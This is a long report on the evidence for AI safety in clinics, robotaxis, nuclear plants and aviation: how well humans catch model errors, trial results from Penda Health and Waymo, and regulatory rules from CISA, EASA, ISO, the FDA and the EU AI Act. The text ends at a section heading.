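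Sources can make a wrong answer more convincing. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 46 dermatology physicians answered 16 questions each, then saw an LLM's answer with its cited sources and could change their own. When a physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the sources supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. The researchers did not assign supportive sources at random, so some of the difference may come from harder questions.

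Nurses may ignore an alarm that is often false. But they are more likely to catch a wrong dose when a usually accurate red light warns them than when they read a paragraph explaining why the dose is appropriate.

### Knowing better than the model

Nurses who read every proposal carefully will still approve a wrong dose if they would have chosen it themselves. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the model showed pathologists a wrong diagnosis in 120 of 5,264 observations. The pathologists gave the same wrong diagnosis in 93 of these. In 81 of the 93, they had also been wrong without the model, so automation bias accounts for at most the other 12, and more vigilance would have prevented few of the 81 errors.

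The dermatology experiment had a similar problem. Chanda and colleagues report that the physicians improved from 70.8% to 82.6% when they saw the model's answers. Their counts also imply how well the physicians worked as a check on the model:

| Final answer | Model was right | Model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right | 577 | 31 |
| Physician wrong | 67 | 61 |

The physicians caught 31 of the model's 92 errors, or about a third. In another 44, they were wrong before they saw the model's answer and stayed wrong. They also gave wrong final answers in 67 cases where the model was right. If they had always copied the model, they would have been right 87.5% of the time. These were multiple-choice questions, and a doctor with a real patient can examine the skin and ask questions. Still, giving the final decision to people who are less accurate than the model can add more errors than it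 removes, and this becomes more likely as models improve.

Routine use of AI may also reduce what people know. Budzyń et al. (2025) studied colonoscopies at four centres in Poland, where 19 experienced doctors had begun to use an AI system that helps to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the system was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. HMP Global Learning Network reports a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop.

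That is a fall of about a fifth, and it remained after the researchers allowed for patients' age and sex. But the study did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, and those who had a colonoscopy without AI after its introduction may have differed in other ways. The study also covered only one AI system, as The Decoder points out. The result is a reason to measure skills regularly, but it does not prove that AI erodes them. The loss might be greater for people who never worked without AI. In 1983, Bainbridge reported a similar concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

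### Time and authority

Bainbridge thought an operator could manage the response to a failure if the process could run for several minutes while they worked out what was happening. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If that was impossible and a failure would be unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built.

If a drug acts slowly, a nurse may have plenty of time to make one decision about a dose, but not to make all of them. If the model revises each dose every minute and a nurse looks after four patients, a new proposal arrives every 15 seconds on average. Clinicians in one of the trials described below took more than ten minutes over each case. The hospital could have the model propose a dose only once an hour, or only when the dose should change by more than a set amount, but it would lose some of the benefit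 of constant adjustment. Thorough checking also uses up the time the model was supposed to save. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) gives a similar warning about replies drafted by AI, based on a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors.

The doctors in these experiments could overrule the model with no consequences. A nurse may need a doctor's agreement to do so, and may have to explain the decision if the patient then gets worse. The power to switch a system off is not enough if managers discourage people from using that power. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch it to manual. She also found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. Laws that require human oversight can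 give the nurse formal authority, but the hospital still has to make it safe for the nurse to use that authority.

### Designs that improve the check

One popular design makes people commit to an answer before they see the model's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance. However, it gave no clear advantage in a randomised trial with 70 American clinicians and a customised version of GPT-4 (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, 2026). Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82%. Both groups did better than clinicians with only conventional resources, who scored 75%, but neither clearly differed from the AI alone, which averaged 87%.

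The trial was too small to detect a difference of three points, and the researchers did not plant errors in the advice, so it provides little evidence of how well each group would catch them. The trial did reveal a flaw in the design, because clinicians who answered first pasted their answers into the AI system before it gave its opinion, and that opinion was then no longer independent. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A hospital that wants its pharmacists to answer first should therefore hide their answers from the model.

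Explanations help when checking them is easier than doing the task from scratch, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*. Otherwise they can make things worse, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* warns that they sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. For the pump, a line such as "calculated for 71 kg, weighed this morning" would be more useful than a paragraph of pharmacology, because the nurse can check it against the bed's scales.

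Directing people's attention to doubtful cases also helps. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it deliberately wrong. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a rating and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average judgement of three LLMs from different families. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging, but the researchers had inserted the errors themselves, and the three LLMs would probably be worse at flagging mistakes that they tend to make too.

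The hospital could instead have a pharmacist and the model each choose a dose independently, and use ordinary software to flag the cases where they differ. Nobody would then have to spot errors in a stream of plausible proposals. In the dermatology experiment, the physician's first answer and the model's answer were both wrong in only 44 of 736 cases. Someone who could always tell which of the two was right would have been correct in 94% of cases, well above either alone. Nobody can always tell, but a second pharmacist could review the disagreements. There would be many to review, since exactly one of the two answers was right in 30% of the experiment's cases, and the hospital would not save any pharmacist's time.

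A person and a model working together sometimes outperform either alone. Everett and colleagues cite work on detecting breast cancer in lymph nodes, in which researchers trained a model to be strongest where pathologists were weakest and to learn when to consult them. More often, the combination outperforms only the person working alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites meta-analyses from 2026 in which doctors with an LLM outperformed doctors without one on average for several kinds of diagnosis, although the results varied a lot and the risk of bias was substantial.

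### How much credit to give a human check

For safety, the number that matters is the share of wrong outputs that remain wrong after someone has checked them.

| Who checked what | Share of errors that got through |
|---|---|
| Very experienced radiologists, mammogram ratings | 55% |
| Inexperienced radiologists, mammogram ratings | 80% |
| Dermatology physicians, LLM answers with sources | 66% |
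| Primary care doctors, drafted messages | 65–75% |
| Lung pathologists, suggested diagnoses | At least 78% |

On these figures, a person who reviews plausible advice reduces errors by a factor of about 1.2 to 2. HSE usually assumes that an operator fails one time in ten, which would reduce errors by a factor of ten. None of these experiments supports that assumption for people reviewing a model's advice, and the people in them would not reach even SIL 1. If the pump model is wrong on 1 chart in 50 and nurses miss two thirds of its errors, about 1 patient in 75 still gets a wrong dose.

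Checking could work better or worse on real wards than in the experiments. Nurses know their patients, and a colleague may catch an error they miss. But most of the experiments contained far more errors than a good model would make, and people become less watchful when errors are rare.

A hospital that wants to claim more can test its own staff. It could plant some of the model's past mistakes among the proposals and use software to block these planted errors from reaching the pump. If the nurses caught about 30 in a row, the hospital could claim with 95% confidence that they miss no more than one in ten. At one planted error per 50 proposals, that would take about 1,500 proposals. Bainbridge warned that artificially raising the failure rate makes operators distrust the system, so planted errors should be about as rare as real ones. The hospital should tell the nurses afterwards which errors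 it planted. It should also count how many good doses the nurses reject, and repeat the test when the model changes or after a year of routine use.

*The AI Danger In the Making* (2026), by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, a professional association, asks Congress to prohibit the use of AI in healthcare, aviation and power systems unless, among other conditions, tests show that the AI helps the people monitoring it to detect and respond to its errors. Without such tests, a hospital should assume that its nurses will catch no more than half of the model's plausible errors, and none that cause harm within seconds.

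## What use in clinics, on roads and in plants has shown

Most people in those experiments judged written cases, where a wrong answer hurt nobody. Those who would judge AI by its safety record want to know how many people get hurt when a system is in use. Some of that evidence now exists, because opaque models have advised on tens of thousands of patients and driven hundreds of millions of miles.

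### A model that checks the clinician

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's supervised internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, reverses the roles described in the previous section. The clinician makes the decision, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, an LLM, checks it for mistakes.

The model reads the notes each time the clinician finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medication, and returns a green, yellow or red rating. Green means no concerns. Yellow comes with a comment that the clinician can open or ignore. Red triggers a warning that the clinician must acknowledge but can overrule. GPT-4o is a general-purpose model, but Penda restricted it to this one task and put local treatment guidelines in its prompt. It cannot prescribe anything.

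*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 40,000 visits at 15 of the clinics. Penda had given the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which visits had involved the tool, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer treatment error in every 14 visits. These figures imply that the raters found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

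Such high error rates cast some doubt on the ratings. When two doctors rated the same visit, they agreed on whether the treatment was wrong only modestly more often than chance would predict. The raters also saw only the notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones, so part of the improvement may be better record-keeping. About a week after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a gap that chance could explain. About 60% of patients gave no answer. OpenAI, which had a stake in the result, paid for the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis.

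The tool's benefit depended on management as well as on the model, because warnings could help only if clinicians saw them and acted on them. One patient in each group died after a visit in which the model had raised several red alerts. One was a young adult with chest pain in the group without the tool, and the software had recorded the alerts without displaying them. The other was an infant with low oxygen in the group with the tool, whose clinician may never have seen the alerts because the display was unreliable in the first weeks. At the start, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert. Among clinicians with the tool, the share fell to 20% after Penda sped up the software, coached its staff and showed clinicians how they ranked against their colleagues.

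### What happened to the patients

A later randomised trial at Penda followed the patients themselves. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues reported it in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the design or analysis.

The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. They counted a treatment as a failure if, for example, the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency care or had received an inappropriate prescription. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. The two groups of clinicians were distributed differently across the clinics. After the researchers adjusted for this, the odds of failure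 were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Expert reviewers again rated the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans as better with the tool.

The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. It could also have missed benefits that take longer than two weeks to appear. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who credits the tool with helping her find a probable heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home.

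The trial provides even weaker evidence about rare harms. Reviewers attributed no serious adverse events to the tool among about 4,700 patients. By the zero-failure rule, this supports a claim that such events affect no more than about one in 1,600 patients. Comparing deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had doctors review 1,469 responses that an earlier version of the tool gave in 2024. Clinicians had to click a button to consult that version. The doctors judged that 115 responses (7.8%) contained harmful advice, and that clinicians had followed at least part of it in 67 cases. The model also reduced a risk in the clinician's own first notes in 118 cases. Follow-up reviews found no patient hurt by the bad advice.

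Penda's own audit of 100 cases, which also covered the earlier version, had found no unsafe advice. If 7.8% of responses were harmful, an audit of that size would find none only about three times in 10,000, so chance is unlikely to explain the result. The auditors probably applied a more lenient standard, or the tool or its use changed between the two reviews. The result a hospital gets from such an audit can depend as much on the auditors' standards as on the model.

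There is better evidence that a much narrower model saves lives. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomised trial with 15,965 hospital patients. The model used an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate each patient's risk of death, and warned the doctor if the risk was high. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients whose doctors could receive warnings had died, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference of about one death per 140 patients.

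This does not prove that narrow models give better advice. Hospital patients die often enough for a trial to detect a difference in deaths, while only six people died during the Penda trial. But narrow models are easier to test, because researchers can choose an outcome that fits the model's one task. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled which outcome to measure for a tool that advises on everything from rashes to malaria.

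### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Penda's clinicians make every final decision, but in Utah the company Doctronic aims to hand one kind of decision to an AI system. Since January 2026 its chatbot has processed requests to renew prescriptions, under a programme that lets state officials waive laws for promising technology. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* restricts the chatbot to drugs that a licensed professional has already prescribed. It cannot change a treatment or renew controlled drugs. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the company also limited it to 191 common drugs and excluded all injectable drugs.

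In the first phase, a doctor must authorise every renewal. Over five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case, and at least one of the two approved in 97% of cases. The sample was small, the company's own doctors reviewed the cases, and automation bias may have made them more likely to agree.

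The Utah Office of AI Policy reported no serious safety incidents after about three months. That is reassuring about the AI and doctors working together, but not about the AI alone, because a doctor could stop any renewal. In the second phase, doctors will check only 10% of cases. If the 3% rate stayed the same, the AI would recommend about 30 renewals in every 1,000 that neither doctor would have approved, and about 27 of those would reach patients without a doctor seeing them. Many would probably do no harm, since the state office had seen no disagreement that posed more than a "minor-to-moderate risk". Still, the second phase needs its own safety record because doctors will no longer check most renewals.

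Perrone (2026) reports in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that eleven members of Utah's medical licensing board asked officials to halt the programme over concerns about side effects and drug interactions. Conventional software can check for interactions, so Utah could require an independent check of that kind without settling whether the chatbot is trustworthy.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

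Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. Software steers, brakes and accelerates, and remote staff can help when a car has trouble. In the five metropolitan areas that Waymo's safety analysis covers, the cars had driven 271 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026.

Waymo compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with the number it would expect from average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The reductions it reports imply roughly these totals:

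| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone was injured | 1,030 | 190 | 82% |
| An airbag went off | 440 | 80 | 82% |
| Someone was seriously injured or killed | 58 | 3 | 95% |

Waymo produced these estimates itself, but outsiders can check much of the evidence. Quartz (2026) reports that the research has been peer-reviewed and that Waymo submits its crash data to federal safety authorities. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than with human drivers. In Austin, however, Waymo's crash rate was higher than the human rate.

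Waymo's driving software relies on neural networks whose workings nobody can read, so this record is strong evidence that an opaque system can be safer than the people it replaces. It is much weaker evidence for the safety of general-purpose AI. The software does one task, on city roads that Waymo has already mapped, and the company can keep the cars out of places where they do badly. A crash is also easier to recognise than a slightly wrong dose. The record therefore supports using a narrow dosing network with a long history at one hospital more than using an LLM that reads any patient's chart.

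### How many deaths to expect

Waymo's figures combine deaths with serious injuries. To see what they could show about deaths alone, we need the human rate. The 275 million death-free miles that Zhao and colleagues required of a driverless car correspond to about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Over Waymo's distance, that gives:

271 million × 1.09 ÷ 100 million ≈ 3 deaths

This is a rough benchmark, because the national average includes country roads, motorways and drunk drivers, while Waymo has driven mostly in cities. But it shows how little a count of deaths can establish so far. If Waymo's cars were exactly as deadly as that average, the chance of seeing so few deaths would be:

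| Deaths over 271 million miles | Chance of that number or fewer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 21% |
| 2 | 43% |
| 3 | 66% |

Even a record with no deaths would therefore only just support the claim that the cars are no deadlier than human drivers. To show with 95% confidence that they are at most half as deadly, Waymo would need to drive about 550 million miles without a death. It drove roughly 50 million miles between March and June 2026, so at that pace it would need almost another year and a half to reach that total.

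The figures for serious crashes are much better evidence, since chance could not plausibly explain three crashes where 58 were expected. Deaths have probably fallen steeply too, but this assumes that about the same share of serious crashes are fatal with and without a human driver. The few serious crashes that robotaxis still have may differ from those of human drivers.

Changes to the software also complicate the calculation. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, cautions that Waymo's cars and software change constantly, so today's system may differ from the one that drove many of those miles (quoted in Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). The long record is better evidence about how Waymo develops and releases its software than about any one version.

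### Barred from the freeway

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, another tried to get around police cars holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred the driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. The order covered only California, but Waymo paused its driverless freeway rides everywhere, as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

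It was the second such pause that year. After similar incidents in May, Waymo made corrections and gradually restored the service from late July, but its cars still entered construction zones. Ordinary software can also need a second repair, but with a neural network engineers can only infer from tests that they have removed the cause, and construction sites vary too much for tests to cover them all.

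Waymo says that nobody was hurt and there were no collisions, so these incidents do not appear in its crash statistics. The human benchmarks in an earlier version of Waymo's safety page were also for surface streets, and passengers could not take freeway trips in California until November 2025. Years of good results on city streets gave little warning of this problem. The DMV sensibly withdrew permission for the conditions in which the cars had failed, but let the street service continue.

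The LLMs that researchers are building into self-driving vehicles might help with such cases, because they were trained on a lot of text about roadworks and police signals. However, Waymo's crash figures are for whole cars, so they can't be used to isolate a language model's effect on safety. That effect would also depend on the model's role. If the model only suggests "this lane looks closed", the rest of the system can still brake for a pedestrian.

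### Nuclear plants: documents and plans

LLMs are used much more modestly in nuclear power than the headlines suggest. Staff at California's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant use generative AI to search documents. *Can an AI Black Box Be Trusted to Run a Nuclear Reactor?* (Zaremba, 2026) describes tools from Microsoft and NVIDIA for companies that want to build new plants, in which generative AI drafts licensing documents and looks for gaps in them.

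Both jobs can affect safety indirectly, even though neither gives the model control of a reactor. A search tool might return an outdated maintenance procedure, which a technician then follows. A drafting tool might leave a hazard out of a safety analysis. People have time to catch such mistakes by comparing the text with the original documents. How often they do so matters more than how many years the plant has run without an accident, because most wrong search results would never cause one.

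China's plans go much further. In July 2026, the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented AI plans for the Accelerator-Driven Advanced Nuclear Energy System (ADANES) at a conference in Shanghai. The plans would use AI throughout a reactor's life, from design to operation and maintenance, including to control physical systems. China is also building a platform where engineers can test the approach. The announcement does not yet provide any evidence of safety in operation.

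Wang Shoujun, the president of the Chinese Nuclear Society, argues that engineers should prepare for AI because it will inevitably enter the industry. That is a good reason to study the risks, but it does not show that they are acceptable. Zaremba also quotes the argument that AI could process many signals from a reactor and shut it down at the first sign of trouble. But plants already have simpler shutdown systems that need only a few measurements. AI could add more by giving operators early warning, with the existing shutdown system left unchanged.

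### Better than what?

Robotaxis still crash, and AI Consult sometimes gives harmful advice, but people do both too, so these errors alone don't settle whether to use the systems. Waymo estimates that average human drivers would have had about 840 more crashes causing injury over the same distance. A regulator who had required a full explanation of the neural networks before allowing robotaxis would have let many of those crashes happen, though not all, because some passengers would otherwise have walked or taken a bus.

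General-purpose AI should be compared with whatever people would use instead, which varies from place to place. Agweyu and colleagues report that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. A second opinion from an LLM is more useful to a clinical officer with no senior colleague to ask than to a hospital team with its own pharmacist. Regulators could therefore reasonably accept a model in Nairobi that they would reject in London.

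The alternative to an LLM may also be older software. Before Penda had an LLM, it built simple decision trees into its records system to remind clinicians of the guidelines for some common conditions. Korom and colleagues report that adherence to guidelines rose within a year from the national baseline of 40% to over 90%, helped by other improvements Penda made at the same time. Penda added the LLM because the decision trees did little for history-taking or for the many conditions they did not cover. A clinic that has neither should not credit an LLM with gains that a much simpler program could deliver.

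On the roads, "average human drivers" is a fairly low bar, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. A sober driver in a new car with automatic emergency braking would be harder to beat. Reimer accepts human drivers as a starting point but thinks robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" to expand, which is partly a judgment about what the public will tolerate. Asking for more than parity also makes sense for safety, because one fault can affect a whole fleet on the same day.

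Performance on test cases is a poor substitute for any of these comparisons. Digital Health Insights describes five experiments with published patient cases and earlier studies in which an LLM outperformed doctors. At Penda, the tool improved the notes and treatment plans, but the trial did not show that patients recovered more often. A hospital considering replacing its pharmacists' doses with the model's should therefore compare patient outcomes as well as how many doses an expert panel approves.

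### What an average can hide

A system can injure fewer people overall and still injure people who would otherwise have been safe. In the evaluation of Penda's earlier tool, the 118 patients whose risk it reduced and the 67 whose clinicians followed harmful advice were mostly different people. If the risks were equally serious, the net benefit is 51 patients, but that does not help a patient whose clinician was right before consulting the model and then followed its harmful advice.

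New technology can also move risk from those who choose it to those who don't. A robotaxi could protect its passengers at the expense of pedestrians, for example by braking less readily when another car is close behind. This does not seem to have happened so far, since Waymo reports 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. But road workers and police officers, who are the people in danger when a car drives into a closure, make up such a small share of the people on the road that their risk could double without visibly changing the overall rate.

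This is a good reason to break down the results by place, condition and group, but a weaker reason to reject a system with a better average, because current practice also distributes harm unfairly. Human drivers kill pedestrians who never agreed to the risk, and overworked clinicians miss some illnesses more often than others.

Dividing the data into groups means that each group needs enough cases of its own. If 1% of the hospital's patients are premature babies, a trial with 3,000 charts will include only about 30 from premature babies. Even if the model makes no mistakes on those 30, the hospital can claim only that the model gets no more than about one in ten of their doses wrong. The hospital could collect more of their charts, perhaps from other hospitals, or avoid using the model for these patients until it has done so.

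## What safety rules now allow and forbid

A hospital that is satisfied with its own evidence may still need a regulator's approval. Cummings wants regulators to keep generative AI out of every safety-critical system, but none of the rules below goes that far. Most require evidence that engineers can hardly supply for a general-purpose model, though they might for a small, frozen model with one task.

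### Industrial plants

The plainest advice about LLMs came in December 2025 from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate, with seven other agencies from the US, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) covers the equipment and software that control physical processes, such as water treatment or traffic flow. The agencies write that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" there, because AI may not be reliable enough and can give operators plausible but false information. Operators are not legally required to follow this advice.

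The agencies sort uses of AI with the Purdue model, a common way to divide a company's computers into layers:

| Level | What it contains | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and motors | Supplying data to train models |
| 1 | Controllers for a single process | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or maintain a safe state |
| 2 | Operators' screens and supervision of one process | Predictive models that give early warning of equipment trouble |
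| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Predicting maintenance needs, recommending actions to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | LLMs and AI agents that improve workflows, analysis of plant data |

The table describes where companies typically use AI, not where they are allowed to use it. Predictive models, which learn from data to forecast or classify something specific, are typical at levels 0 to 3, and LLMs at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. At level 1, a small trained model that maintains a safe state performs something close to a safety function, and CISA does not object. Its strongest warning is therefore about broad models such as LLMs, although it counts opacity as a risk with both kinds. CISA considers it an open question whether current tools for explaining models are good enough for industrial use.

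Operators should check whether an established technology would meet their needs before choosing AI. CISA illustrates the assessment with a fictional company that wants to predict an industrial generator's failure 30 days ahead. The company needs past sensor readings and maintenance records. It must keep data traffic below 80% of the network's capacity and false alarms rare. The project succeeds if downtime falls by 25%, maintenance costs fall by 15% and overall equipment effectiveness rises by 10%. The model only recommends maintenance, so staff have days or weeks to question a bad recommendation.

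This example is weak on safety. The only risk CISA lists is that staff might replace equipment too early, although a missed failure could do much more harm. CISA also leaves out the comparison it has just asked for, such as whether a simple vibration alarm would be enough.

Where AI influences control directly, CISA recommends keeping a human in the loop and setting thresholds at which the plant reverts to conventional automation or manual control. The automatic fallback is probably the better protection, given how many wrong recommendations people accepted in the experiments described earlier. CISA suggests that operators refine their models with new plant data and test them in simulation before use, and it does not ask them to freeze the models. The guidance is voluntary and involves no approval process, so no system has been approved under it.

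### Aircraft

Aircraft makers do need approval, which in Europe comes from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). EASA published its first proposed rules on AI in November 2025 and expects them to maintain the current level of safety. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as the wheels-up alarm did, and unsupervised learning, in which it looks for patterns in unlabelled data. EASA plans to add generative AI later.

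Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as ruling out learning during operation in certified environments. Developers could retrain a model offline and introduce the new version through a controlled, documented change. EASA also intends, at first, to limit how serious the effects of a model's failure may be. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, takes a stricter position and considers "black box" systems unsuitable for aircraft, air traffic control and maintenance. That would exclude many narrow networks as well as LLMs.

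*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) is a draft standard from a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards. It covers only models that learned from labelled examples and no longer change, and only functions up to level C, where the worst effect of a failure is "major". Manufacturers cannot use it for functions that the hazard analysis puts at level A or B. An LLM would probably not qualify even at level C, because LLM training usually includes reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. The committee has left that method for a second edition.

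The committee explains the limit as caution about a new technology, but the arithmetic of testing also supports it. For large airliners, regulators expect failures with major effects to occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. By the zero-failure rule, showing this with 95% confidence takes 300,000 hours without such a failure, which 100 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year would complete in one year. For failures with hazardous effects, the maximum rate is one in 10 million hours, and the same fleet would need a century. Level C is therefore about the highest level a fleet trial can justify when nobody can analyse the model.

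The committee had planned to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's WG-114 page still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a non-binding concept paper for comment that adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with no person present. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the paper's opening chapters, EASA thinks no one can yet certify artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical machine that could do any job. But the concept paper does cover today's LLMs, and EASA would accept ready-made ones under strict limits on how much harm a failure could do.

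The concept paper also describes a possible replacement for tracing code to requirements. Developers would define the conditions in which the system is meant to work, known as its operational domain, then show that their data represents those conditions and that the model works on examples it was not trained on. For the wheels-up alarm, they would have to decide whether a failed altimeter is part of the domain. If it is, they need examples of it, and if it isn't, something else has to handle it. The boundary would be much harder to draw for a model that reads free text.

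Tools that engineers use on the ground could face lighter rules. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) writes that a tool may not need separate approval if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. An LLM could therefore write code for an aircraft, as long as the code passed the usual checks. If engineers relied on its output without those checks, the LLM would need approval to a standard that matched the risk.

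As of October 2025, regulators had not certified any safety-critical AI for civil aviation, according to AOPA, an association of American pilots and aircraft owners. Daedalean hoped to be first with a system that detects other aircraft in camera images, which American and European regulators were reviewing at the same time. This is a narrow perception task, very different from an LLM giving orders. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that by September 2026 companies were demonstrating cockpit AI at an EASA event in Cologne, and the agency was moving towards requirements for each area of aviation. Halldale quotes a flying school's head of training as saying that EASA does not expect to approve decision-making systems, even under human supervision, before 2035.

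### Factories, hospitals and nuclear plants

In factories, the main standard is still IEC 61508, which contains the SIL limits. Its 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults in safety functions at SIL 2 or above, but this advice was not written with LLMs in mind. The standard also requires engineers to analyse the impact of every change to safety software. In practice, this rules out a model that keeps learning while it runs.

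ISO's 2024 technical report deals with newer models by sorting AI into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I AI under existing standards. Existing standards are not enough for Class II, but engineers know other methods that can show whether the model has the properties it needs. For Class III, nobody knows a sufficient set of methods. The narrow dosing network, with its twelve inputs, might get into Class II. An LLM that reads the whole chart probably belongs in Class III, in which case there is no recognised way for it to perform a safety function itself. It could still control equipment if a conventional safety function protected people from its mistakes.

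The 2024 report gives only guidance. ISO and the IEC began work on a technical specification, TS 22440, to turn that guidance into requirements. Certification companies and regulators approve products, not ISO or the IEC.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges medical devices by their intended use, so it neither bans nor exempts generative AI. In October 2024, FDA officials wrote that the agency had authorised almost 1,000 devices with AI, but none based on an LLM. A month later, the agency asked outside advisers what evidence it should require for generative devices. The hospital's supplier would have to state its model's intended use and show that the model is safe and effective for that use, which is easier for "adjusts one blood-pressure drug in adults" than for "chooses doses". In guidance from 2023, the FDA also asks manufacturers of devices that adjust treatment automatically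 from a patient's measurements to plan a fallback in case automatic control fails.

The FDA allows manufacturers to change their models but controls how they do so. A manufacturer can submit a plan that describes future changes and how they will be tested. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. Such a plan could cover retraining the narrow dosing network on another year of charts, but it could hardly cover replacing an LLM with its successor, because the supplier cannot describe in advance how the successor will differ.

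Nuclear regulators in Britain, Canada and the US published joint principles for AI in September 2024. They said that the probability of an AI component failing is hard to calculate, and advised companies to design the rest of the plant to tolerate such failures. The principles are not binding and neither approve nor prohibit particular kinds of model. Anyone who wants to put an LLM into a reactor's shutdown system would still have to meet the existing requirements for that system, and there is no agreed way to calculate the LLM's failure rate. The generative AI at Diablo Canyon avoids the problem because it only searches documents.

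### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which applies across industries, defines a safety component as a part that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. If a product such as an infusion pump already needs an outside body to assess it, AI that serves as its safety component counts as "high-risk". The manufacturer then has to manage risks throughout the product's life, use suitable training data, keep records, and enable people to oversee the system. The system must also be appropriately accurate and robust.

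The Act sets no numerical failure rate, so it leaves the hardest question, how much accuracy is enough, to technical standards and the bodies that assess products. It also does not require anyone to explain a model's weights. It covers generative models like any others when a manufacturer builds them into a safety component. Models may keep learning after sale, and the manufacturer does not need a new assessment for changes it specified in advance.

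As passed in 2024, the Act applies these duties to safety components of regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to delay them until August 2028 at the latest. No product has had to pass this assessment yet. In aviation, the duties apply to manufacturers through EASA's own rules.

### Khlaaf and Myers West on risk thresholds

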